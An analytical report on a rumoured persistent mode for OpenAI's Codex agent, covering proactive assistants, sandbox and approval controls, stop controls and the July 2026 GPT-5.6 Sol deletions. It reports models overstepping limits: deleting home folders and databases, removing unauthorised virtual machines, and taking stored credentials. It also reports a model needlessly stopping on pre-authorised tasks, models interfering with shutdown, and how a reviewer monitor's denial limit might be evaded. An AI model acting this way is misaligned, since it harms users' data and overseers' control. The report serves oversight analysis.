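| Goal | The user | The model, within the user's objective | Success as judged by the agent, an obstacle, the budget or the user | In a progress display, and when the goal stops |
| `codex exec` | A person, a script or an event | Whoever wrote the command | The agent's final message | In the output or a new pull request |
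| Watch and fix | A check every ten minutes | Whatever fails on the pull request | Probably a merge or closure | Unclear |
| Persistent mode | The user at first, then the harness | The model | The user puts it to sleep | When the agent chooses to send a message |

Codex already chooses some of its tasks, so self-chosen work, the one feature that looks new in the table, would be only partly new. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample automation in which the agent goes through the user's edits from the past 24 hours and fixes a bug in them, without being told which bug. In another, it reads the past day's sessions and improves any skills that caused trouble. Vaughan also lists a tool that lets the model create a goal, and OpenAI suggests that users discuss a project with Codex and then ask it to set the goal itself.

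In each of these cases, the user has asked the agent to look for work and told it where to look. Persistent mode would make the agent look for work by default after any request. If a user asked for one bug fix, the agent would also look for related work, even though the user had not written a prompt defining what counts as related.

Making the stopping point optional is arguably a bigger change. OpenAI repeatedly advises users to define "done" before the agent starts on a goal, and its advice on thread automations includes a stopping condition. Persistent mode lets the user leave this out, so the agent may finish every useful follow-up and still have no agreed point at which to stop.

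Sending unrequested messages is a smaller step, because automations already report findings without a new request each time, although the user does set up the report.

A user could come fairly close to Persistent mode today by attaching a thread automation to a session, with a prompt to look for useful follow-ups to the last finished task and to report only when something important has changed. The agent could adjust its own schedule, but it would still be tied to one session, and the user would have to set this up each time. OpenAI would largely be adding convenience, which affects how many people leave an agent running and how much thought they give to its instructions first.

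The released features are less restrictive than the unreleased Persistent mode in one respect. Automations run without approval prompts unless an organisation's administrators forbid it, so the sandbox and the user's rules are the main limits on what the agent can do. The Persistent-mode template instructs the agent to stop and ask before making an unauthorised change to an outside system.

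## ChatGPT Pulse and experiments with assistants that act unasked

ChatGPT Pulse was an earlier OpenAI product that chose its own tasks and messaged users without being asked. OpenAI released it in September 2025 and withdrew it in the summer of 2026. Pulse only did research, so if it misjudged what a user wanted, the result was little more than an unwanted suggestion. In Persistent mode, a similar mistake could also leave unwanted changes in the user's code.

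### ChatGPT Pulse

Each night ChatGPT went through a user's saved memories, past chats and feedback, guessed what the user would find useful and researched it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) gives examples such as ideas for that evening's dinner and next steps in training for a triathlon. Users could also let ChatGPT read their Gmail and Google Calendar, but OpenAI left this access off by default. In the morning ChatGPT presented its research on five to 10 illustrated cards, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). A card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question.

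In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, argued for this kind of product by comparing it to a good human assistant, who learns what an employer is trying to achieve and doesn't wait for instructions. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* agreed that chatbots would become more proactive, but questioned how often people want one to contact them unprompted.

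Some of Pulse's guesses were good. A student who tried it early had been chatting about arranging time off during a grant in Taiwan, and the next day Pulse suggested timing trips to the release of train tickets. The student described the advice as several steps ahead of the conversation. OpenAI warned that Pulse could also guess badly, typically by offering tips for a project the user had already completed.

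Pulse was at first available only on phones, to subscribers of the expensive Pro plan. OpenAI intended to extend it to the Plus plan and eventually to everyone, and it added a web version. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that Pulse would end in 14 days. The product's help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, still listed only Pro users at that time.

OpenAI's stated reason was that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. It moved daily updates into scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. OpenAI gave no usage figures with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell whether people ignored the cards, the nightly research cost too much, or the company had a better place for the feature.

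The remark about steering fits what users reported. Many of the students began to find Pulse useful only after they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. A developer who praised Pulse in January 2026, in the OpenAI forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, had first spent a few weeks adjusting it.

OpenAI kept pursuing unrequested messages. As a replacement, it suggested a scheduled task that asks ChatGPT for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails", which still lets ChatGPT choose the subject. On 28 October, OpenAI began letting dots, its always-on agents, text Pro users in the United States with updates that might be relevant.

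### Experiments with programmers

Researchers have tested proactive assistants on programmers under more controlled conditions. The early experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their results on the quality of suggestions are less relevant to current assistants. The results on interruption are probably still more applicable, because they depend on people as well as models.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python for 40 minutes, half the time with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one of three proactive versions. The standard proactive version waited for a pause in typing and offered up to three suggestions, at least 20 seconds apart. The second also let students preview a suggestion as an edit to their code. The third cut the wait to five seconds and offered five suggestions at a time.

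| Version | Gain in test cases passed over ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The students who received more frequent suggestions still got more done than with ordinary chat. But fewer than half wanted to keep the assistant, and several called it distracting or annoying, which a company measuring only output would have missed.

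The gain in output is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the proactive versions being able to read the student's code, which the ordinary chat assistant could not do. One student said they preferred the proactive version for this reason. A fairer comparison today would be with ordinary Codex, which already reads the project and runs the tests.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave 18 programmers three tasks each and compared three versions of a coding assistant. The first mostly waited for a prompt. The second acted unprompted, sending chat messages and editing the code directly. The third also had a visible cursor and discussion threads attached to particular lines, so that the programmer could see what it was working on.

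Programmers took about 19 seconds to take in a response from the proactive assistants, compared with 34.5 seconds for the one that waited to be asked. But they didn't finish their tasks significantly faster. On a seven-point scale of disruption, they rated the waiting assistant 1.56, the proactive one 4.61 and the proactive one with a cursor 3.78. The difference between the two proactive assistants was not statistically significant.

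Timing strongly affected how programmers responded to interruptions. They responded to about two-thirds of the interventions that came just after they had run their program, but ignored about half of those that came whenever they completed a block of code. Many of the latter only acknowledged the work and offered more help. Idle programmers were often thinking hard, though the researchers had assumed they would welcome a suggestion. Persistent mode could have a similar problem, because a user who writes nothing after the agent's answer may have left for the night or may still be reading.

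A later field study was closer to ordinary work. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days in May and June 2025. The assistant offered advice on code quality at three points in their work, and the researchers logged 229 offers.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer opened the suggestion | Developer dismissed it |
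|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished change to the project's history (a commit) | 155 | 52% | not given here |
| After the developer wrote an ambiguous prompt | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The result for finished changes is encouraging for Persistent mode, whose proactivity instructions also apply when a piece of work is complete. But a developer who opens a suggestion does not necessarily want an agent to carry it out. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

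### Effort saved and understanding lost

Supporters of proactive help can point to evidence that it consistently saves effort. Developers in the field study took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code the assistant offered unasked, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the conversation. Many people also don't know what to ask for. In the student experiment, a third of those with proactive help wrote their own tests on the system-building tasks, compared with 13% of those with ordinary chat, even though the instructions asked everyone to write them.

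The same response times may have less favorable explanations. People may ask for help with harder problems than an assistant finds by itself, and the answers then take longer to read. They may also accept an unrequested suggestion without studying it. Some of Pu's participants worried about this. They said the code looked convincing, that they moved on too quickly, and that they or their colleagues would struggle to maintain it later. One of them said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt." Another didn't mind, since colleagues in a company rewrite code anyway.

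These experiments lasted minutes or days, so they can't show how a programmer's understanding of a project changes over months. The worry seems more serious for Persistent mode than for the tools tested, which mostly offered hints and partial code to someone at the keyboard. An agent working overnight could finish several changes before the user reads the first.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey about more recent tools, 203 developers reported that coding agents reduced their workload but that supervising them was still mentally demanding. They stepped in mostly to correct a misunderstood task. An agent that chooses its own tasks has more chances to misunderstand what the user wants.

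### Can current models find the right work?

Better models might remove much of the annoyance by guessing better. Microsoft's *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this. It simulated six months in a company, with emails, chats, calendars, documents and business records, and put each of 17 models in the position of 44 employees. Without being told what to do, each model had to find and carry out the requests that the employees had not yet dealt with, 120 in all.

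The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over three runs. A false alarm is a task on the model's list that the employee did not need to do. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and covers both finding the tasks and completing them.

| Model | Tasks missed, of 120 | False alarms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 6.7 | 0.65 |
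| Grok 4.7 | 7.0 | 74.0 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.3 | 12.6 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.7 | 127.0 | 0.23 |

The best models were good at finding work. Across all 17 models, about 60% of the false alarms were about requests that someone had already answered, much like Pulse's tips for finished projects. Another 28% were about work that belonged to a colleague.

Grok scored high despite 74 false alarms because the researchers let each model carry out only the tasks that matched a real request, so the false alarms did not lower its score. In a real company, the agent might have sent dozens of people a second answer to a question they had already settled.

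GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI offers in Codex, found nearly everything but then stopped to ask or reported itself blocked on 41% of the tasks it attempted, although the researchers had authorised all changes in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 7.3%. Much of GPT-6.1 Sol's caution was misplaced, since other models completed some of the same tasks from the same records. An agent that did this overnight would either wake the user or spend hours waiting for an answer.

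All 120 tasks began with a request from someone. Persistent mode's follow-ups often would not, so the agent would have to judge what the user would welcome. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this by putting 16 models through 198 conversations with a simulated user. One part measured whether the model offered a useful next step after completing a task. This was difficult for the models, and their results on six standard benchmarks did not predict their performance well, so a model that is excellent at fixing bugs may be mediocre at deciding what to do next.

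Both tests used simulated people. There is still little data on whether current models choose follow-up work that real programmers want, and the field study's reliability ratings are discouraging, though dated.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

OpenAI tells the agent to use its messaging tool "sparingly" but gives no numerical limit. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Horvitz, helps give the word a meaning by proposing that software should weigh the expected benefit of acting against the expected drawbacks. Horvitz tried this in LookOut, an email assistant. Mutlu explains in a university lecture that LookOut decided when to help schedule meetings.

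Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, given what the software has observed. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, set out the calculation, which in plain notation is:

EU(act) = *p* × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)

EU stands for expected utility, the average value over the two possibilities. The software makes the same calculation for doing nothing and picks the option with the higher result. Asking the user can be a third option, with its own values.

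The overnight example from earlier in this report included one message of this kind. At 12:15 a.m. the tests had passed, and the agent asked whether it should repair the same mistake in a second settings screen. Suppose that the repair would save the user 30 minutes, that reading and answering the question takes five, and that finding and undoing an unwanted repair takes an hour. These figures are invented. In minutes gained or lost, compared with saying and doing nothing, the choices are:

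| The agent's choice | User wants the repair | User doesn't want it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +25 | −5 | 30*p* − 5 |
| Repair without asking | +30 | −60 | 90*p* − 60 |

Asking is better than staying silent when 30*p* − 5 is above zero, which means *p* is above about 17%. Repairing is better than asking when 90*p* − 60 is greater than 30*p* − 5, which means *p* is above about 92%. Between those two values, the agent should ask.

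But those figures assume that the user is awake. If the message wakes the user and takes up 20 minutes of their time instead of five, the value of asking drops to 30*p* − 20. Asking and repairing are then both worthwhile only when *p* is above two-thirds, and above that point repairing is always better, so asking is never the best choice. Penalizing interruptions heavily can therefore push an agent towards acting without permission, which OpenAI presumably did not intend by "sparingly". The template's rule against inferring permission from "knowledge of the user" counters this.

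The sensible solution is to hold the question until 7 a.m. The repair isn't urgent, so waiting does almost no harm, and the question will again take five minutes. A message at night is justified only if the minutes it could save compared with waiting until morning, multiplied by the chance that waking the user would prevent the loss, exceed the 20 minutes it takes from the user. Sending the news that all tests have passed at night saves no time. If the agent's upload has broken the shared code and eight colleagues in another time zone will each lose half an hour, the message could save 240 minutes, so a chance of just over 8% is enough. By this standard, "sparingly" would mean no messages on most nights, one list in the morning, and an immediate warning when delay would do real damage.

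Since 9 October, some Pro users have seen a suggested next message in the Codex desktop app after the agent responds. They can press Tab to accept the suggestion, but Codex doesn't send it until they choose to. Ignoring a bad suggestion takes a second or two, so the suggestions don't have to be very good.

The agent's choice depends on its estimate of *p*. Developers in the field study opened 52% of the suggestions that followed a finished change, which is a rough figure for *p* but probably overstates how many would have wanted the work done. Even at 52%, asking in the morning saves the user about 11 minutes on average, while repairing without asking loses about 13. An agent that wrongly estimated *p* at 95% would make the repair, expecting to save 25 minutes.

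Feedback could correct such errors. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) describes a level of proactivity at which the agent uses the developer's reactions to adjust when it speaks, what it does and how it presents the result. An agent working overnight would get little of this feedback until morning, and might make the same wrong guess several times before then.

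## Codex's sandbox, approvals and stop controls

The damage a wrong guess can do while the user is away depends on what Codex can change. According to its template, Persistent mode won't widen the agent's permissions. Codex and the computer's operating system partly enforce this through limits that the mode would reportedly leave unchanged. For anything those limits allow, the restriction depends on the model following a sentence in its instructions.

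Even if OpenAI fully keeps the promise, the agent might do more than the user expected. By default, Codex may edit any file in the project. In an ordinary session it uses that permission to fix the bug the user described, but in Persistent mode it could use it all night on tasks it chose itself.

### What the sandbox blocks

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes. In read-only mode, Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write, the default for local work, it can also edit files and run routine commands in the workspace, which is the folder where the user started Codex plus the computer's temporary folders. Full access, which the settings file calls `danger-full-access`, removes the sandbox.

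Commands have no network access in the first two modes unless the user turns it on. Codex can still search the web because its default search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

The operating system enforces the sandbox restrictions, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The restrictions also apply to any program that a command starts, so a test script can't write outside the workspace either. If the system can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

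In workspace-write mode, permission to write includes permission to delete, so an agent could delete every source file in the project without asking. It could not delete the project's history, because Codex blocks writes to the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git stores earlier versions. The user could recover anything already committed, but not uncommitted edits. Codex also protects the project's `.codex` folder so that the agent cannot loosen its own settings there.

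The sandbox restricts a command only while the command is running. OpenAI warns that after Codex edits a file, other programs or people may run it outside the sandbox. If the agent rewrites a build script overnight and the user runs it the next morning, the script has all of the user's permissions.

Connected apps such as email, the browser and Codex's cloud service have separate controls, so an agent that can't write outside one folder may still be able to send a message to the whole company.

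### Limits that exist only as text

An enforced limit works regardless of why the model requests an action. The template's sentence about scope and the "do-not rules" that OpenAI suggests putting in `AGENTS.md` are instructions, which work only if the model still has them in context, reads them as the user meant them and follows them.

Compaction can erase an instruction such as "don't touch the database", but not an enforced limit. Permission profiles, which OpenAI offers in beta, are named sets of file and network rules. If the user has blocked the database folder in one, the block remains after compaction because Codex stores it outside the conversation.

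Users can turn many instructions into enforced limits this way. A profile can make password files unreadable or allow network access to only one address. Command rules can allow, forbid or require a prompt for commands that begin with particular words. But no profile or rule can express the condition that Persistent mode's follow-up tasks depend on, "only if this supports the finished work".

Bugs can also cause enforced limits to fail, and some recent bugs have affected features that Persistent mode would probably need. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) quotes an August fix for resumed and copied sessions that silently went back to default permissions. According to release notes collected by Releasebot, OpenAI fixed another bug on 18 November that made child sessions lose existing sandbox restrictions.

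### Who answers when Codex asks

The approval policy determines what happens when Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox. With `on-request`, Codex asks for approval, while with `never`, a command the sandbox blocks fails without a prompt. The `granular` policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects the rest. Older guides also list `untrusted`, under which Codex asked before any command that might change something, but OpenAI removed it on 20 August.

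The name `never` is misleading because the approval setting's effect depends on the sandbox. With workspace-write, it is stricter than `on-request` because nobody can grant an exception during the run. With full access, Codex runs without sandbox limits or approval prompts.

Since April 2026, a second model has been able to answer approval requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and results, and the exact action awaiting approval, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions where its policy allows them, needs sufficient authorisation from the user to approve high-risk ones, and must refuse critical ones. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run.

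The desktop app offers the main combinations as "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full access". OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, says users must enable the last two in the app's settings before choosing them. Since August, terminal users have been able to turn on the reviewing model with the flag `--approve-for-me`, without editing the settings file, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026).

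*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of the reviewer's work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

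The reviewer greatly reduces interruptions, but its accuracy varies by type of risk. In tests on synthetic cases, it blocked 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, where text the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. It blocked 90.3% of overeager actions, such as transferring data the user had not meant to share or making an irreversible change. The rate for overeager actions is more relevant to Persistent mode, which instructs the agent to look for extra work. At the time, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort. OpenAI found that stronger models judged both risk and user intention better, so a current version may miss fewer of these actions.

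People may not judge permission requests better than an automated reviewer does. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* cites Anthropic figures showing that users approve 93% of an agent's permission prompts, while an automated reviewer missed 17% of real overreach. Most requests are harmless, and OpenAI's reviewer approves an even larger share, so the 93% doesn't prove that users are careless. Still, someone who has approved dozens of requests in an afternoon probably doesn't read the next one very closely.

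Frequent prompts also lead users to weaken the limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that some switch to full access, and that a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command starting with `python`, which can do almost anything. One settings file allowed Codex to start a second Codex with no sandbox. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's administrators don't offer full access to staff, and users can't override this.

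### Five tasks the agent might choose

An agent in Persistent mode might pick any of the tasks below after finishing its assigned work. The examples assume that the user started Codex in a project folder and has added no exceptions. Pushing a branch means uploading a separate line of changes to the team's shared repository.

| Self-chosen task | Workspace-write, `on-request` | Full access, `never` | What the written instructions require |
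|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function | Runs without a question | Runs | The change must support the finished work |
| Install a package | Asks, because the download needs the network | Runs | The same, since the package goes on the user's own machine |
| Push a branch | Asks, because the upload needs the network | Runs | Permission, because it changes an outside system |
| Email a colleague | Asks if a command sends it; a connected email app has its own approval settings | Runs if a command sends it; the app's settings still apply | Permission, because it affects someone outside |
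| Delete an old folder in the home directory | Asks, because the folder is outside the workspace | Runs | The task must be within the scope of the user's request |

If the user had chosen model review with workspace-write, the requests in the second column would go to the reviewer. It would probably approve a well-known package, and might approve the push if the user had already asked for one. It should reject the deletion, because deleting is hard to reverse and nothing the user wrote authorises it.

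The old folder is also where the two boundaries differ most. The template's rule about outside systems protects what is beyond the user's computer, while the sandbox protects everything outside the workspace. Family photographs in the home directory are outside the workspace but on the user's computer, so only the sandbox specifically protects them. Full access removes the sandbox and leaves only the sentence about scope, which won't help if the model believes that deleting old files is part of the job. GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions in July 2026 happened in full-access mode.

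Email is the reverse case. The template requires permission to send a message through a connected app because the message leaves the user's system, but the sandbox doesn't apply. Codex can ask for approval when the app's tool is labeled as having side effects, so this protection depends partly on how the app's developer described the tool.

The sandbox would similarly fail to contain edits to a project folder that synchronises with colleagues' computers. It treats every such edit as local, although the colleagues may receive it within seconds.

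### An approval request at 3 a.m.

When `on-request` approvals go to a human reviewer, the session waits for a response. Crosley warns that an interactive Codex session stalls at the first approval prompt if nobody is there to answer it.

In OpenAI's snapshot, about one action in 14 needed approval. An agent that takes four actions a minute, the pace in the earlier cost estimate, would reach its first approval request after three or four minutes on average. Checking the server tests, the sort of waiting job the template seems to have been written for, also needs the network. With the default settings, Persistent mode would therefore spend most nights waiting for approval. People who want it to be useful will have to open the network, write command rules, use model review or switch to full access, which takes the least thought.

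When the approval policy is `never` and the sandbox mode is `workspace-write`, the command fails and the agent tries to continue without it. The user finds out only if the agent mentions the failure or the user reads the session history.

Model review can answer an approval request without waiting for a person. After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user, and not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. This is another written instruction, but Codex also enforces a limit by interrupting the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn.

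Persistent mode could weaken this limit by accident. If each wake-up counts as a new turn, the denial count resets each time, and an agent that gets two denials per wake-up could continue until morning. Public accounts of the mode don't explain how it would count turns.

Requests to control another app on the computer would still wait for a person, because the reviewer can't approve them. The user can later look through up to ten recent denials per session and approve one for a single retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse it again.

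How long an approval lasts also matters more when a session has no planned end. Users at OpenAI can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. In the overnight example, if the user had approved uploads at 10:15 p.m. for the session, Codex would have allowed the second upload at 11:30 without a prompt. It would also allow an upload three weeks later without a prompt if the session were still running.

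### Approving an action is not approving the task

Codex asks for approval when an action crosses a boundary, regardless of the task. Suppose the agent decides on its own to replace the project's testing library. It might edit 60 files without asking for approval, then ask to download one package. The user sees that the package is popular and harmless and approves the download, without ever being asked whether the project should change its testing library.

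The reviewing model has much the same limitation. It receives a transcript and can compare the download with what the user wanted, but it decides only whether that one action should run. If the agent never had to leave the sandbox, as with the renamed function, the reviewing model would not receive the task at all. Judging the choice of task would require monitoring the whole trajectory, as OpenAI did with a long-running internal model.

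Users can partly make up for this with existing settings. If Persistent mode worked in read-only mode, the agent could examine the project overnight and leave a list of proposed follow-ups for the morning. It would have to ask before its first edit, so it couldn't get far on a task it had chosen itself without the user noticing. This would limit the agent considerably, though, because it also couldn't run the project's tests without approval. Plan mode, in which Codex works out a plan before it changes anything, also lets the user judge the task first, but someone has to be there to read the plan.

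### What interrupting Codex stops

When the user interrupts Codex, the harness ends the current turn. The model can act only when the harness calls it, so this is an effective way to stop the model in that session. Interrupting doesn't undo what the turn has already done, and it may not stop everything the turn has started.

A development server or a long data import is a separate program and may continue after the turn ends. If the agent has pushed a branch, the tests run on someone else's machine. Other sessions also continue, since Codex can run several at once, locally or in the cloud. Schedules remain in place too, so interrupting Monday's dependency update does not cancel the one due the following Monday.

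Codex version 0.169.0, released on 13 November, fixed a bug in which a delayed stop signal could interrupt a later turn instead of the one the user meant to stop.

| What the user does | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts a turn | The model's work in that session | Programs already running, other sessions, scheduled runs |
| Pauses a goal | Work towards that goal, even after the session reopens | Other sessions and scheduled runs |
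| Quits the desktop app | The app's local sessions and scheduled local runs | Cloud tasks; some interrupted sessions resume when the app reopens |
| Locks the screen | Nothing, in some cases | The agent's use of Mac apps |
| Lets the computer sleep | Usually all local work | Cloud tasks |

Quitting the app has been a less dependable way to stop a run since OpenAI added automatic resumption in November. When the user reopens the app after quitting or a crash, the interrupted session resumes if it was active in the previous 24 hours and the user is signed in to the same account. This is convenient after a crash, but someone who quit the app to stop a run may find it running again.

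According to Owen's *Codex Goal Mode & Remote Computer Use*, OpenAI released a feature in May that lets the agent keep operating Mac apps while the screen is locked, so locking the screen is no longer a reliable way to stop it. Codex can also keep the computer awake during long tasks, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026) recommends because Codex may stop working if the computer goes to sleep. Both features are useful to people who want long runs to finish, but together they leave fewer ways to stop an agent without finding the right button.

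### What "put to sleep" would have to cover

The public accounts of Persistent mode don't establish what putting the agent to sleep would do. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* speculates that an ordinary interruption would put it to sleep. Codex would save its state and suspend the session until the user reopened it or a message arrived through `codex queue`. In that design, another Codex session or any script able to queue a message could wake the agent. A user who puts the agent to sleep because it is doing something wrong would want it to stay asleep until a person wakes it.

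Ending the current turn would also be too little, because the agent sets its own next check. A full stop would have to:

- cancel the next wake-up and hold any queued messages;
- stop the sessions and background programs that the job has started, including those in the cloud;
- suspend automations that the agent has created or rescheduled;
- withdraw open approval requests, so that a user who clears old prompts in the morning doesn't restart the work;
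- remain in force after the app or the computer restarts.

Stopping everything immediately can itself cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through renaming a function in 40 files would leave a program that doesn't run, and one stopped halfway through a database change might do worse damage. OpenAI could offer two commands, one that lets the agent finish the current step and one that stops it immediately. For an immediate stop, the harness would also need to record where the work stood, because the template has the agent write its own record before a planned sleep, and a sudden stop leaves no time for that.

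In either case, the harness should enforce the sleep rather than ask the model to stop, because some models have interfered with shutdown procedures in experiments. This is fairly easy within one session, since a model that receives no calls can't act. To stop work spread across several sessions, a cloud service and a set of schedules, Codex would need a complete list of everything that began with the user's original request. The public accounts of Persistent mode don't mention such a list.

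## The GPT-5.6 Sol file deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, in July 2026. Within about a week, several developers reported that it had deleted files or data they had not asked it to touch. The deletions happened during ordinary work and involved no attacker. They were separate from that month's break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model "comparable in scale" to Sol played the main part in the break-in.

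### What users reported

Matt Shumer, a technology investor who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. According to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026), his screenshot showed Sol running `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents without moving them to the Trash. Sol was doing a cleanup task at the time, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). Sol's message to Shumer said that it had detected the problem and stopped the command, but that many files were already gone.

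Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, lost the database behind a live product. He had asked only for a little test data to try the app on his own computer, according to 鹭羽 (2026) in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*. Sol produced the data, ran some tests and then began clearing tables. It reported that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often wipe the database first so that each test starts from the same state. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier.

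Sol finished Joey Kudish's task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of a job. The subagent deleted files from Kudish's home directory, and he restored them from backups.

On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* treats this statement as confirmation of the incidents, and Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* links it to Shumer's Mac. But Sottiaux named no users in the published quotations, and his explanation about home directories doesn't account for an emptied database. OpenAI therefore confirmed that such deletions happened, but the details of each case come from the users and their screenshots. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель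 OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, cautions that a few accounts don't prove that the model alone was at fault.

Sottiaux said the deletions happened "extremely rarely" but gave no figure. Codex had 5 million weekly users, so even a problem that affected one in 100,000 of them would have affected about 50 people.

### How the wrong folder was deleted

Willison (2026) reproduces Sottiaux's account of the most common cause. The user had enabled full access, without the sandbox or model review to check the agent's actions. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, but deleted the real home folder by mistake.

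`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up. On a Mac it normally holds the location of the user's documents, photographs and settings, such as `/Users/anna`. Programmers sometimes change it during a test so that the program uses an empty folder and doesn't touch the real settings, so the step that led to the deletions may have begun as a precaution.

These commands are an invented illustration of how it can go wrong:

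```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
run-the-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line sets `HOME` to a temporary folder, and the last deletes whatever folder `HOME` refers to at that moment. If all three lines run in one terminal session, only the temporary folder is deleted. If the agent runs the last line in a new session, `HOME` has its usual value again and the same command deletes `/Users/anna`.

A safer script would give the temporary folder its own name, such as `TEST_HOME`. If that name weren't defined in a new session, the command would delete nothing.

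### What OpenAI had published before the release

OpenAI had warned about a broader version of this problem. It published a preview of the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, on 26 June and the full version on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) attributes misbehavior in coding mainly to overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively. Sol tended to act as if it could do anything the user had not "explicitly and unambiguously" prohibited.

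In one case inside OpenAI, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which OpenAI calls 1, 2 and 3. When Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

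In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job, all without the user's authorisation.

To measure how often such things happened, OpenAI had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue the same partial records of real coding work by its staff, using simulated tools. An automated monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did. That level covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and never saw Sol reach level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the simulated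 one 42% of the time.

A separate test measured whether models protected users' data. OpenAI planted user changes among the files for a task, and the model had to do the task without overwriting them.

| Model | Protected the data | Protected the data and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

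OpenAI called Sol's protection score "slightly below" its predecessor's. If the score is the share of trials in which the data survived, failures rose about 40%, from 12 to 17 in 100. The test is deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. It also concerns edits that get in the way of a task, which is a different problem from deleting a home folder.

OpenAI had given earlier models extra written warnings against overwriting data, both in testing and after release. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, partly to let the model work more independently. The lower score could come from the new model, the missing warnings or both.

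### An ordinary slip or a model that oversteps

Sottiaux called the home-folder deletions an "honest mistake", meaning that the model had intended to delete something else. This is plausible, since human programmers also write scripts that delete the wrong folder, and other models had caused similar losses. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported losing 700 gigabytes when an earlier Codex model, told to remove unnecessary files from a project, began deleting the whole C: drive.

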